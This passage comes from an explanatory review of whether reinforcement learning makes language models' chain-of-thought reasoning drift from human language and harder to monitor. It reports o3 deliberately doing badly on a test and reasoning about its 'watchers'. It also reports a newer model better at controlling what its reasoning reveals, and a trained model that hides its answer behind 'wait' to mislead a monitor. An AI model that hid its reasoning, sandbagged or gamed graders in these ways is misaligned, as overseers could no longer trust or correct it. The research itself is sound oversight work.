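Part of the gap may also reflect the readers' familiarity with one human style. Fine-tuning taught the models to write like GSM8K's worked solutions, and chat models have probably seen many solutions in that style. If so, text from a person who writes differently might also have scored lower.

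Low accuracy could also explain the gap, since a solution that goes wrong halfway is hard to predict from its first half. Llama and Gemma were less accurate after RLVR than after fine-tuning. But when Sullivan and Koller compared the RLVR models with earlier fine-tuned versions of similar accuracy, the gap grew slightly, which largely rules out the difference in accuracy as the cause. About three quarters of Llama's solutions and nearly nine tenths of Gemma's were still wrong, so the result mostly concerns failed solutions.

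In a second version of the test, the readers were models from the other four runs of the same kind. The Llama and Gemma models trained by RLVR did worse at reading one another's reasoning than the fine-tuned ones did. Sullivan and Koller infer that each run drifted in its own direction, and they warn that even a model with the same training might be a poor monitor. However, the fine-tuned models had all imitated the same solutions, so they were bound to write alike. The RLVR runs clearly shared less of a common style, but it is harder to say how far apart they ended up.

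Evidence from larger models suggests that RLVR usually changes little of the text. In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared 32-billion-parameter Qwen models before and after RLVR on competition mathematics. At each position in the trained model's solutions, they compared the probabilities the two versions gave to the next token. These probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions with one training method and more than 98% with a more conservative one. Supervised fine-tuning changed more positions than RLVR.

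Even where the probabilities had changed, the trained model's most likely token was usually among the original model's top three. The few changes still had a large effect on accuracy. The original model solved about 8% of problems from the AIME competition. When Meng and colleagues inserted an average of 38 tokens per solution from the model trained with the conservative method, accuracy rose to about 25%.

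These results make it less likely that rewarding only the answer normally produces a private language, at least on problems a model can already solve some of the time. They fit the idea that models drift little when they can build on existing behaviour. They don't contradict the theorems, which concern what RLVR permits.

### What a step check would change

Sullivan and Koller studied rewards for answers alone. Their definition can be extended to training with a step check, though the calculation here is not theirs. Suppose a check accepts both ways of solving the face-mask problem, which people use 90% and 10% of the time. A model that uses them 0.1% and 99.9% of the time passes every check and earns full reward. Its drift is

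0.9 × ln(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.999) ≈ 5.9 nats

Drift rises by about 2.1 nats each time the model's use of the common method falls by a factor of ten, and it can rise without limit. Yet the model is only reasoning the way one person in ten does, which would not seem alien.

A stricter check doesn't help, because this kind of drift depends on what the model has stopped writing. If the check rejects a mistake that people make, a model can earn full reward only by never making that mistake, which makes its drift infinite.

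Reversing the comparison measures strangeness better. The reversed measure averages, over the solutions the *model* writes, the log of how many times likelier the model is than a person to write each one. The model above scores about 2.3 nats, roughly the maximum of ln 10, which is set by the tenth of people who use the rarer of the two methods.

Another way to count the masks is (3 + 2)² − 3² − 2². Even if only one person in a million would write it, a check that tests only validity accepts it.

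| What the check accepts | What the model writes | Drift from human language | Reversed measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two usual methods | The less common one, 99.9% of the time | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| The two usual methods | The less common one, always | Unlimited | 2.3 |
| These and the one-in-a-million method | The one-in-a-million method, always | Unlimited | 13.8 |

By the reversed measure, drift can be at most ln(1/p), where p is the share of people who would write the rarest solution the check accepts. A step check therefore limits how strange the reasoning can become only to the extent that it rejects what people would not write. Lean's kernel tests only validity, so it leaves far more room for strange reasoning than OpenAI's labellers did.

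Developers can also keep the reversed measure down with the usual KL penalty in reinforcement learning, which runs in the same direction but compares the model with its own starting point rather than with people. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers of reasoning models often dropped this penalty to help the models learn. Drift penalties are becoming popular again now that models use tools, but they mostly limit drift from the version of the model that produced the training attempts. This makes training steadier without tying the model to its original way of writing.

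### When RLVR makes reasoning easier to monitor

RLVR can also make a model's reasoning more informative. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to write long chains of thought. They rewarded only correct answers and a simple format, not openness.

To test monitorability, they added misleading hints to problems, such as a line claiming that a Stanford professor favours answer B. A larger model, the monitor, then read each chain of thought and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is roughly the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. For example, a monitor that catches 60% of influenced answers and clears 90% of uninfluenced ones scores 0.54.

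The gains depended on the training problems and came mostly in the first 300 of 800 updates:

| Training problems | Gain by update 300 | Further gain by update 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except following instructions | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best score from any version saved in that period. They are also averages, which obscure some losses, such as the Qwen model's reasoning becoming less monitorable on code problems after training on science. A model's reasoning did not reliably become more monitorable as the model got better at a task.

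The difficulty of the training problems also affected the score. The DeepSeek model's average score was 0.39 after training on mathematics problems it already solved in at least half of its attempts, and 0.21 after training on problems it solved less often. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the model received too little reward on hard problems to develop consistent habits. Raising the limit on chain-of-thought length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens lowered the score from 0.36 to 0.29, though accuracy rose slightly.

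Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to sharpening, in which a model concentrates on fewer ways of writing. On medical questions, versions of the DeepSeek model with less varied text had clearly higher monitorability scores. More monitorable versions also attended more to the question, both while reasoning and while answering. When answering, however, they did not attend more to their own reasoning, and in many cases attended less. The researchers warn that this could make models seem more monitorable than they are, since a model might mention a hint even if its reasoning did not determine the answer.

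This does not conflict with the theorems of Sullivan and Koller. Under their definition, a model that settles on one clear and familiar way of writing has drifted far from human variety, even if it is now easier for a monitor to follow. The experiments are compatible too. Xiong and colleagues started with models that could already reason and found the largest gains on problems within the models' reach, while Sullivan and Koller found no loss of legibility in Qwen, which also had useful behaviour to build on. But the tests measure different things, because a monitor can spot a mention of a professor's hint in clumsy prose, and a reader can predict the answer from a clear argument that leaves the hint out.

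Other experiments suggest that rewarding only the answer does not reliably produce faithful reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning can raise a model's reward while the model still fails to mention the shortcuts it takes. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that the reasoning of models that work with both images and text often became less faithful as training on answers continued.

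## How readable is the reasoning of current models?

When outsiders can read a model's raw reasoning, it is usually close to ordinary English, though often clipped. The clearest exception is OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, which repeated odd words for long stretches and gave some familiar words new meanings. Researchers disagree about whether training on answers tends to produce such text or whether it was a quirk of OpenAI's methods.

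### Gibberish from a badly configured server

Faulty servers caused part of the unreadable reasoning measured in one widely discussed study. The study, Arun Jose's 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, used GPT-4o to score models' reasoning, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. DeepSeek's R1 averaged 4.30 on 100 difficult science questions, compared with 4.59 for R1-Zero and 3.78 for QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. Some of R1's text was nonsense, such as "Mom likes y'all base abstracts".

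R1's weights are public, so many companies run it on their own servers. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the writer nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment with a different company hosting the model, and the average score fell to about 2.3. No solution scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original paper.

The more readable R1 also gave better answers, with 40.5% right and 28.8% wrong (the rest were partly right), compared with 36.6% and 40.3% on the original server. On the questions where the original text had been least readable, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. If the gibberish had been an efficient private language, R1 should have done worse without it.

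This convinced Jose that bad server set-ups had contaminated his results. He had also heard that GPT-4o sometimes gave bad scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar problems with using a language model as a judge, and with reproducing illegible reasoning in open models at all.

Jose still thinks a model might get some use out of unreadable text, even if readable text would help it more. In another part of his study, he sampled 100 attempts at each of 100 questions. More legible attempts were more accurate on some questions and less accurate on others, and overall there was very little correlation between legibility and accuracy.

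### What o3 and its successors wrote

OpenAI doesn't show users o3's raw reasoning, but it has allowed researchers to publish excerpts. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) reproduces several from a 2025 paper by Bronson Schoen and colleagues about training models not to scheme. In one, o3 has deliberately done badly on a test and must report whether it did so. It writes "they escalate—they vantage—they escalate—they disclaim" and repeats some of these words more than ten times. Then it writes "Ok I'm going insane" and returns to the question.

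Some of o3's odd language was not repetitive. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one sample, the instructions forbid code, and the model's reasoning includes the option of using some anyway, along with the concern that "They can inspect vantage of conversation". The word "vantage" has no clear meaning here, but a reader can tell that the concern is that someone will find out.

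Other words acquired special uses during this training. The model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" at first, but later used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might be overseeing or grading it rather than to anything in the task. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these words only through extensive manual reading. The terms in the repetitive passages, such as "disclaim" and "overshadow", were easier to find because the model used them far more often than people do.

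Words used with altered meanings may be a bigger problem for a step check than repeated words. A labeller would probably reject a line that repeats "disclaim" ten times, but could easily mistake "watchers" for characters in the scenario and pass the line without noticing that the model was reasoning about its graders.

GPT-5 had a similar habit. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested but attributed the test to the wrong organisation, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Schoen and Nitishinskaya aren't sure this was a mistake, because "Redwood" seemed to have become a word for nearly anything connected with AI safety or evaluation. A commenter on 1a3orn's typology points out that the GPT-5 reasoning METR published also contained blocks of dots. Nearly every block had exactly 16 dots, so GPT-5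 probably wasn't using them to count.

In November 2025, METR examined 81 transcripts from two versions of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5. One transcript, about whether to reuse old solutions to programming problems, includes the warning that "some may be invalid due to banned crates or code illusions". Crates are packages of code in the Rust language, and METR takes "code illusions" to mean solutions that may not be valid. METR thought the reasoning was similar in character to GPT-5's, perhaps with fewer odd expressions, but the sample was too small for a confident comparison. OpenAI told METR that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

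GPT-5.3-Codex, a later model, mixed languages more than GPT-5 did. A commenter on *the unintelligibility is ours* quotes OpenAI's system card, or safety report, for the model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English and were more common when the reasoning was stuck in a loop.

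By September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company was more worried about what the reasoning left out. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) distinguish legibility from coverage, which is good if the chain of thought contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. o3's odd vocabulary mainly affected legibility. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better at controlling what it writes there. That is closer to a loss of coverage, and it can happen in ordinary English. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary and seemingly unrelated text.

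### Why other models read more normally

In the replies to *the unintelligibility is ours*, nostalgebraist reports having read reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other model families, and found nothing nearly as strange as o3's. Some of those models were more capable than o3 and had probably received more reinforcement learning. If greater ability required strange text, their reasoning should have been at least as hard to read as o3's.

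That is one person's impression, and text that reads like normal English can still be hard to use. Roytburg and colleagues found that the best-performing reasoning models were among the least legible to weaker models, and that reward models don't inherently score legible reasoning higher.

Anthropic's Claude models have a reputation for writing especially ordinary English. Schoen thinks this is because Anthropic trained on the reasoning text. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it directly supervised the chain of thought of models before Claude 4.5 during reinforcement learning. Later models first learned to imitate reasoning written by the earlier ones, so they could have inherited the style.

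Some of the later models also had their reasoning graded by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* lists Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos among them. It also reports that the language models that assigned rewards could read the chain of thought in some of the training for recent OpenAI models. Recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore not clean evidence of what happens to reasoning when training doesn't grade it.

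The other explanation is that a model tends to keep its clear reasoning if it has it when reinforcement learning begins, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' findings. nostalgebraist leans towards this view but expects the result to depend on messy details of training.

The case of o3 complicates Schoen's explanation. During safety training, OpenAI had o3 imitate examples of reasoning, and Schoen says almost all of the extreme repetition appeared after this training. Training on the reasoning text therefore doesn't always make it more readable, though imitating examples may have a different effect from rewarding text that a grader likes.

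nostalgebraist also objects that Schoen's view seems compatible with any observation. If a model's reasoning is hard to read, that counts as evidence that reasoning drifts by default, and if it is easy to read, the developer must have done something to keep it that way. This is a fair criticism of using Claude or Gemini as evidence for either side, since outsiders seldom know enough about how companies trained them. But Schoen also has evidence that doesn't depend on guessing about other companies, because he and Nitishinskaya watched the meanings of words change during o3's training. That shows such drift can happen, though one model can't show that it is the default.

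### Six possible causes of strange text

1a3orn lists six explanations for strange reasoning text and suggests how to tell them apart. More than one could apply to the same model.

| Possible cause | How it would work | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New language | Odd words let the model think more efficiently | Removing them lowers accuracy a lot, and their frequencies follow the same law as words in human languages |
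| Accidental by-product | Training reinforces words that happened to appear alongside good reasoning | Removing them lowers accuracy little or not at all |
| Context refresh | Filler puts some distance between the model and a failed approach | Odd words come in long runs, and models that can use tools write fewer of them |
| Deliberate obfuscation | The model hides its thinking from readers | Odd words are more common where someone is likely to be checking for misbehaviour |
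| Natural drift | Nothing keeps the wording in place, so it wanders | Penalising odd wording costs no accuracy |
| Conflicting tendencies | Two learned habits interfere with each other | Odd words appear on unusual questions and don't become much more common during training |

When solving science puzzles, o3 used the word "marinade" 8,344 times as often as people do. In tests of its alignment, it used the word 6,943 times as often. This is evidence against deliberate obfuscation, because a model trying to hide misbehaviour should use such words more in the alignment tests, unless it had learned to disguise everything equally.

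*OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* argues that o3's reasoning was optimised to be illegible to the "watchers" and may have formed under adversarial pressure. But "vantage" and "illusions" appear in samples from before o3's safety training, and those samples also contain statements that a model hiding its thoughts would have had good reason to hide, such as "we only care about grade for this conversation".

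Conflicting tendencies can't easily explain words like "watchers", which became much more common as training went on. Natural drift could, but 1a3orn doubts that it fully explains them, because penalising non-human language seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. The evidence for that reduction is indirect. R1's performance fell slightly when DeepSeek rewarded it for keeping to one language, but nobody knows whether penalising o3's vocabulary would have had the same effect.

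The passage in which o3 says it is going insane is 1a3orn's main example of context refresh. A person who is stuck might go for a walk, but a language model can only write more tokens, so writing nonsense might help it get unstuck. If that made success more likely, training would reinforce the nonsense. Schoen's finding about safety training weakens this explanation, because if o3 picked up most of its repetition after OpenAI had it imitate examples, the repetition could have arisen even if it never helped o3 solve anything.

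The evidence for accidental by-products is better. 1a3orn compares a model that repeats useless words from successful attempts to an athlete who keeps wearing the socks from a winning game. Meta researchers saw something like this in their open-weight coding model CWM, according to a report that Schoen quotes in a comment on the typology. Gibberish usually earned less reward and became rarer at first, but it could increase later if some attempts containing it succeeded and training reinforced them.

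Jose also favours a version of this explanation. He expects that removing the odd words would still do slight damage, because each extra token gives the network another pass in which to compute, whatever the token is. He also points out that a model might do worse on the removal test merely because it isn't used to reasoning without those words.

The special uses of "watchers" and "scoreboard" look more like the beginnings of a new language, since the words mean something and the model uses them to think about its situation. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya didn't test whether the new meanings helped o3 earn more reward, so drift could also have produced them. 1a3orn adds that one cause can lead to another, so a word might start as a by-product, survive because it happens to help the model start afresh, and only later acquire a use in its reasoning.

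### Human notes or drifting words?

1a3orn also wrote *the unintelligibility is ours*, which traces DeepSeek V3.2's clipped reasoning to the notes people write in a hurry. After reading hundreds of chains of thought from this and other open-weight models, 1a3orn thought their shorthand always came from people.

Several replies accept much of this but don't find it reassuring, because people's private notes can be unreadable too. One commenter compares o3's reasoning before safety training to notes typed on a phone, in a shorthand that has evolved over the years and that nobody else could follow. By that comparison, the reasoning is hard to read partly because the reader lacks the writer's context, and a glossary might remove much of the difficulty. Another commenter points out that people mostly use language to communicate with one another, which keeps its meanings shared. Training that rewards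 only the final answer doesn't require the chain of thought to be understandable to a reader.

1a3orn replies that new jargon doesn't make a new language, and that bored nine-year-olds could invent more than "watchers" in five minutes. Schoen answers that familiar words change their meanings unless developers intervene, and that this can make misbehaviour harder to spot. He says nobody claims models are inventing a language from nothing. Their positions are closer than they first appear, because V3.2 could be imitating human notes while o3's words were drifting.

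They also disagree about how much weight to give the evidence from o3. 1a3orn first suggested that the published excerpts might be one-in-a-thousand oddities, then withdrew the suggestion when another commenter pointed to the word counts. But readers still see only examples that someone has selected. 1a3orn also counts o3 and GPT-5 as a single piece of evidence, guessing that OpenAI trained GPT-5 partly on o3's reasoning. If so, GPT-5 may have picked up "Redwood" and "illusions" from o3, and its use of them doesn't show that the same drift happened twice.

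Ordinary English might also carry information that readers miss. A commenter on 1a3orn's typology notes that a writer can call a plan firm, robust, sound, reliable, reasonable, accurate, clear or smart. Choosing one of eight words can convey three bits of information, and a long text contains many such choices. 1a3orn replies that these words already differ in meaning, so a model can simply use those differences.

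### What outsiders can see

Developers trained most of these models mainly to get results, so the strange text is weak evidence of what training on step scores would produce. A step check would have penalised some of it, but the altered words might have passed.

Outsiders also see very little of the raw reasoning from closed models. METR needed special access to read the reasoning of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and OpenAI had to approve the report before METR could publish it. Google used to show Gemini's reasoning but replaced it with summaries. Open models are easier to study, but DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, so nostalgebraist had no official version to compare with the two servers.

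Even where the raw text is available, strange wording need not mean strange reasoning. In one of METR's tests, an executive called Kyle is about to delete the AI when he becomes trapped in a life-threatening situation, and the AI can cancel the emergency services. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max wrote "if Kyle incapacitated perhaps wipe stops". With the missing words put back, this is an ordinary inference that the deletion may not go ahead if Kyle is incapacitated. The model then considered human safety, and it didn't cancel the emergency services in any of its ten attempts.

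## Do readable steps mean that a model reasons as people do?

Readable steps are weak evidence that a model reasons as people do. A model can describe a schoolbook method after reaching its answer in another way, and on easy questions it often reaches an answer long before its written reasoning states one. On hard questions models depend more on what they write, but even then much of the computation does not appear in the text.

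### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). The researchers traced the computation and found that the model had used a different method.

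The network worked along separate pathways at the same time. One estimated the sum from the rough size of the two numbers and got a result near 92. Another used only the last digits and a memorised fact, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two results together determine the answer. People also memorise one-digit sums, but unlike the schoolbook method, the network's method includes a rough estimate and no carrying.

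A network's neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the team trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at once. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 9. To learn what the arithmetic features did, the researchers ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when each feature was active. They then traced the answer, 95, back to the features that contributed to it and the earlier features that activated those.

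The diagram describes the substitute model, so the team checked it by changing activity inside the real one. When they reversed the activity of the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, keeping the same tens digit but ending as if it were adding 9 and 9. Reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, which fits that pattern less well. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal, where it had to work out the year. Replacing that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the year from 1995 to 1998.

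Lindsey and colleagues confirmed that the same features were active in the conversation where the model claimed to have carried the 1. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately, and that it learned the explanations by imitating those in its training data. Their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and even then it captures a small part of what the network does. The study shows that a model's explanation can differ from how it computed the answer, but not how often this happens or how current models add.

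A step check would pass the model's explanation, because both sums are correct and easy to check, and the conclusion follows. The claim that the model took these steps is false, but checking that 6 and 9 make 15 doesn't test that claim.

However, the model gave this explanation after its answer, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer. If the model had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, it could have used those words to work out the tens. Several teams have tested whether models do use their written steps this way.

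### Training on the wrong reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested whether reasoning has to be relevant to be useful. In *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), the group trained small networks of about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The networks started from scratch, with no earlier training on human language.

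The reasoning came from A*, a standard search algorithm. At each turn, A* explores the cell with the lowest sum of the steps taken to reach it and its distance to the goal, measured as if there were no walls. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of this search and a correct path. For a second set of networks, the team shuffled the records so that each maze was paired with the search record from a different maze. The table shows how often each network found a path in new mazes of the type it had trained on.

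| What the training examples contained | Mazes without loops | Mazes with randomly placed walls |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | – |
| Paths and correct search records | 79.9% | 56.2% |
| Paths and records from other mazes | 83.3% | 89.1% |

Irrelevant records helped at least as much as correct ones. As a strict step check, the team also wrote a program that replays a search record and rejects it at the first illegal move. Networks trained on shuffled records never produced a record that passed. When networks trained on correct records found a correct path, the record behind it was valid 97.7% of the time for mazes without loops and 81.1% for mazes with random walls.

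In one case, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths widened the gap between finding correct paths and producing valid records. The network trained on correct records for mazes with random walls improved from solving 56.2% of them to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For mazes without loops, that share stayed at about 98%.

Networks were less accurate when a small share of their training records was irrelevant than when none were, but accuracy recovered as that share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that consistent records matter more than correct ones.

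The result doesn't carry over well to a model already trained on human text. The team repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 50,000 mazes without loops and search records written in English. On mazes like those in training, the model reached 99.7% accuracy after training on paths alone, so the records could hardly help. On mazes with longer corridors, it solved 78.2% after training on paths alone, 99.3% with correct records and 76.6% with irrelevant ones.

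Training on irrelevant records still made the model far more accurate, so the team considers these results largely consistent with the earlier ones. But training on paths alone did as well or better, so the irrelevant records added nothing. The main experiment is good evidence that a network *can* benefit from meaningless reasoning, but weak evidence that current models do, since their words had meanings before anyone trained them to reason.

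### Counting to 100 before answering

In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that a language model could do better on some problems after producing meaningless filler, such as dots. The filler helped only if the model had trained with it, and only on problems that divide into parts a network can work on in parallel.

More recent models don't need the special training. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models, including open ones with 235 and 397 billion parameters. The models had to multiply two four-digit numbers or calculate an expression with five to seven operations, and answer immediately without writing out any steps. In one condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 appeared between the question and the answer. The sequence was the same for every problem, so it carried no information about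 any of them.

| Model | Expressions, no filler | Expressions, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on the expressions, but it had to write the filler itself because its provider doesn't let users insert text into an answer. Writing the filler could have distorted the result, and the same applies to GPT-5.5.

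The gains from filler can't come from the meaning of the numbers. Each extra token gives the network more room to compute, but that doesn't fully explain the gains. In one test with Qwen3-235B, filler still improved multiplication when researchers prevented the filler tokens from using information from the question, so the model couldn't have used those tokens to work on the problem. Filler also helps much less than written reasoning does on the same problems.

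Newer models probably have this capability too, but these tasks are no longer a good test of it. GPT-5.5 solves nearly all of the problems with no filler and no written steps, so filler has little room to improve its results. When such a model does write out its arithmetic, a reader can't assume that it needed to.

Baherwani and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-235B to use readable text in unusual ways. In one experiment on grade-school problems, the model earned reward for right answers and lost some if the original model could find the answer from the same reasoning. It learned to state the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong one. The original model followed the later argument. A person would take "wait" to mean a change of mind, but the trained model used it as a cue to go back to its first answer.

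A step check would catch this trick because the later argument is faulty. A model that hid its solution to one problem inside valid reasoning about another would be harder to catch. The researchers gave the model incentives to do that too, but it found easier ways to earn the reward and never did so.

### Which steps affect the answer?

A model may use some of its written steps and ignore others. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of individual steps in open models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, stopped the reasoning there and asked for the answer. If the model uses the step, the change should affect its confidence in its original answer.

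They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The second test can detect a step that looks unnecessary only because earlier steps contain the same information. The score is the average size of the two effects:

score = ½ × ( |p₁ − p₂| + |p₃ − p₄| )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the model's confidence with the original and the altered step when the earlier steps are intact, and p₃ and p₄ are the corresponding values when the earlier steps are not intact. If altering a step lowers confidence from 0.900 to 0.896 in the first case and from 0.300 to 0.296 in the second, the score is 0.004. The researchers call steps with scores of 0.005 or less decorative.

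On the competition problems in MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super. Many of the decorative steps were calculations, and in some the model appeared to check its work. In one example, a model wrote a correct check but still gave a wrong answer based on an earlier line that the researchers had altered.

Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of Nemotron's accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. The team also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened solutions. Its reasoning on MATH became a third shorter, and its accuracy stayed at 88%.

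These models are recent, so the finding is reasonably current for open models. But the percentages probably overstate how much of the text is useless, because the test measures only a step's immediate effect on the answer. If a model defines a variable in its second line and uses it in its tenth, changing the second line may have no immediate effect because the model can't yet predict the answer. This may be one reason later steps scored higher on average. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss some of a step's effects on the answer.

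### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that the difficulty of the question matters. They studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that take several steps to answer.

The researchers looked for the model's eventual answer at many points in its reasoning. They trained a probe, a small network, to predict the answer from the model's activations. They also interrupted the model and made it answer immediately. Then they used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify from the text so far which answer, if any, the model had settled on. If the first two methods find the answer well before Gemini does, the model is writing as though it were still undecided.

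This happened often on the recall questions. For 215 of the 522, the probe predicted R1's eventual answer with at least 90% confidence throughout. One question was about what people had meant by the term "New World Order". R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's prediction never changed.

On the science questions, the probe started near chance and improved along with the reader. The team measured how differently their accuracy rose as the text went on, with zero meaning they rose together. R1 scored 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. GPT-OSS's scores differed less between the two sets, at 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions a model may reach an answer before the text shows it.

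R1 sometimes switched answers on the recall questions too. One question was about what a line of code would do in Python 3. R1 first favoured the answer that was right for Python 2, and the probe's prediction matched. At step 38, R1 wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to the other answer. Such reconsiderations were about half as common per step in responses where the probe's confidence was high throughout. Boppana and colleagues infer that a phrase like "wait" usually reflects real uncertainty, although they found that neither the phrase nor the change inside the network consistently came first.

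The team also used the probe to stop reasoning early. On the science questions, stopping once the probe's confidence reached 80% kept 97% of the accuracy and halved the number of tokens. So a model doesn't need all of its written reasoning, even on questions where it needs some.

### Is the text a form of thought?

Kambhampati thinks it is a mistake to treat intermediate tokens as thought, and his group's *Position* (2025) asks researchers to stop describing them that way. The paper blames this habit for two unsupported assumptions: that correct or readable text goes with correct answers, and that longer text means a harder problem.

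He told Quanta Magazine that he accepts that reasoning models work, but he explains why differently. He thinks they draw on their training data through "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning. In his view, the written tokens make a useful answer easier to retrieve, much as muttering to yourself can jog your memory, and the particular words hardly matter. He also finds it implausible that a model would describe its reasoning before giving a solution, since describing the reasoning is harder than guessing the solution.

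The main reply is that models have to use their written reasoning on hard problems, because a long calculation doesn't fit into a single pass through the network. Korbak and colleagues made this argument in 2025, while accepting that a chain of thought may be unfaithful on simpler tasks. R1's results on the science questions support their view.

But a model could need the text without using it as a reader would. The tokens could serve as workspace and have a meaning private to the model, or no meaning at all, as the filler experiments show. The better evidence against Kambhampati is that changing the content often changes the answer. Zhao and colleagues found steps where altering a few numbers greatly affected the model's confidence, and Sullivan and Koller's models became less likely to give their original answer when given reasoning from another problem.

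Valmeekam and colleagues, in Kambhampati's group, write that intermediate tokens need not be meaningful, and that any meaning might be a fortunate result of human reasoning in the training data. This leaves open that the tokens can be meaningful, and it is compatible with most of the evidence. But if the training data reliably produce models whose words affect their answers in roughly the ordinary way, that origin doesn't make the text less informative. Kambhampati's objection is strongest for easy questions, where the answer often comes before the reasoning, and for models whose reasoning has moved away from human text.

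### Comparing models with people

Even if the text reflects how a model reached its answer, it could still differ from what a person would say. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared about 192,000 pieces of reasoning from 18 models with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud while they worked on 30 problems that the models also solved. The researchers looked for 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, such as working backwards, checking a result and noticing a gap in one's own knowledge.

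The models showed nearly all of these elements but used them differently. They most often started building a solution before working out what the problem involved. When models or people reasoned successfully, they first identified the relevant features and constraints. On problems without a clear definition or a checkable answer, people monitored their own thinking more than models did.

When people went wrong, their reasoning became incoherent and they said more about their own uncertainty, but models' wrong reasoning stayed coherent. A human judge checking steps may rely on confusion as a sign of error, and so could miss a model's mistakes.

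Some of the difference comes from habits that instructions can change. When Li and colleagues told the strongest models to follow the order of steps found in successful reasoning, their accuracy on the ill-defined problems rose by 9.7 percentage points, but weaker models got worse.

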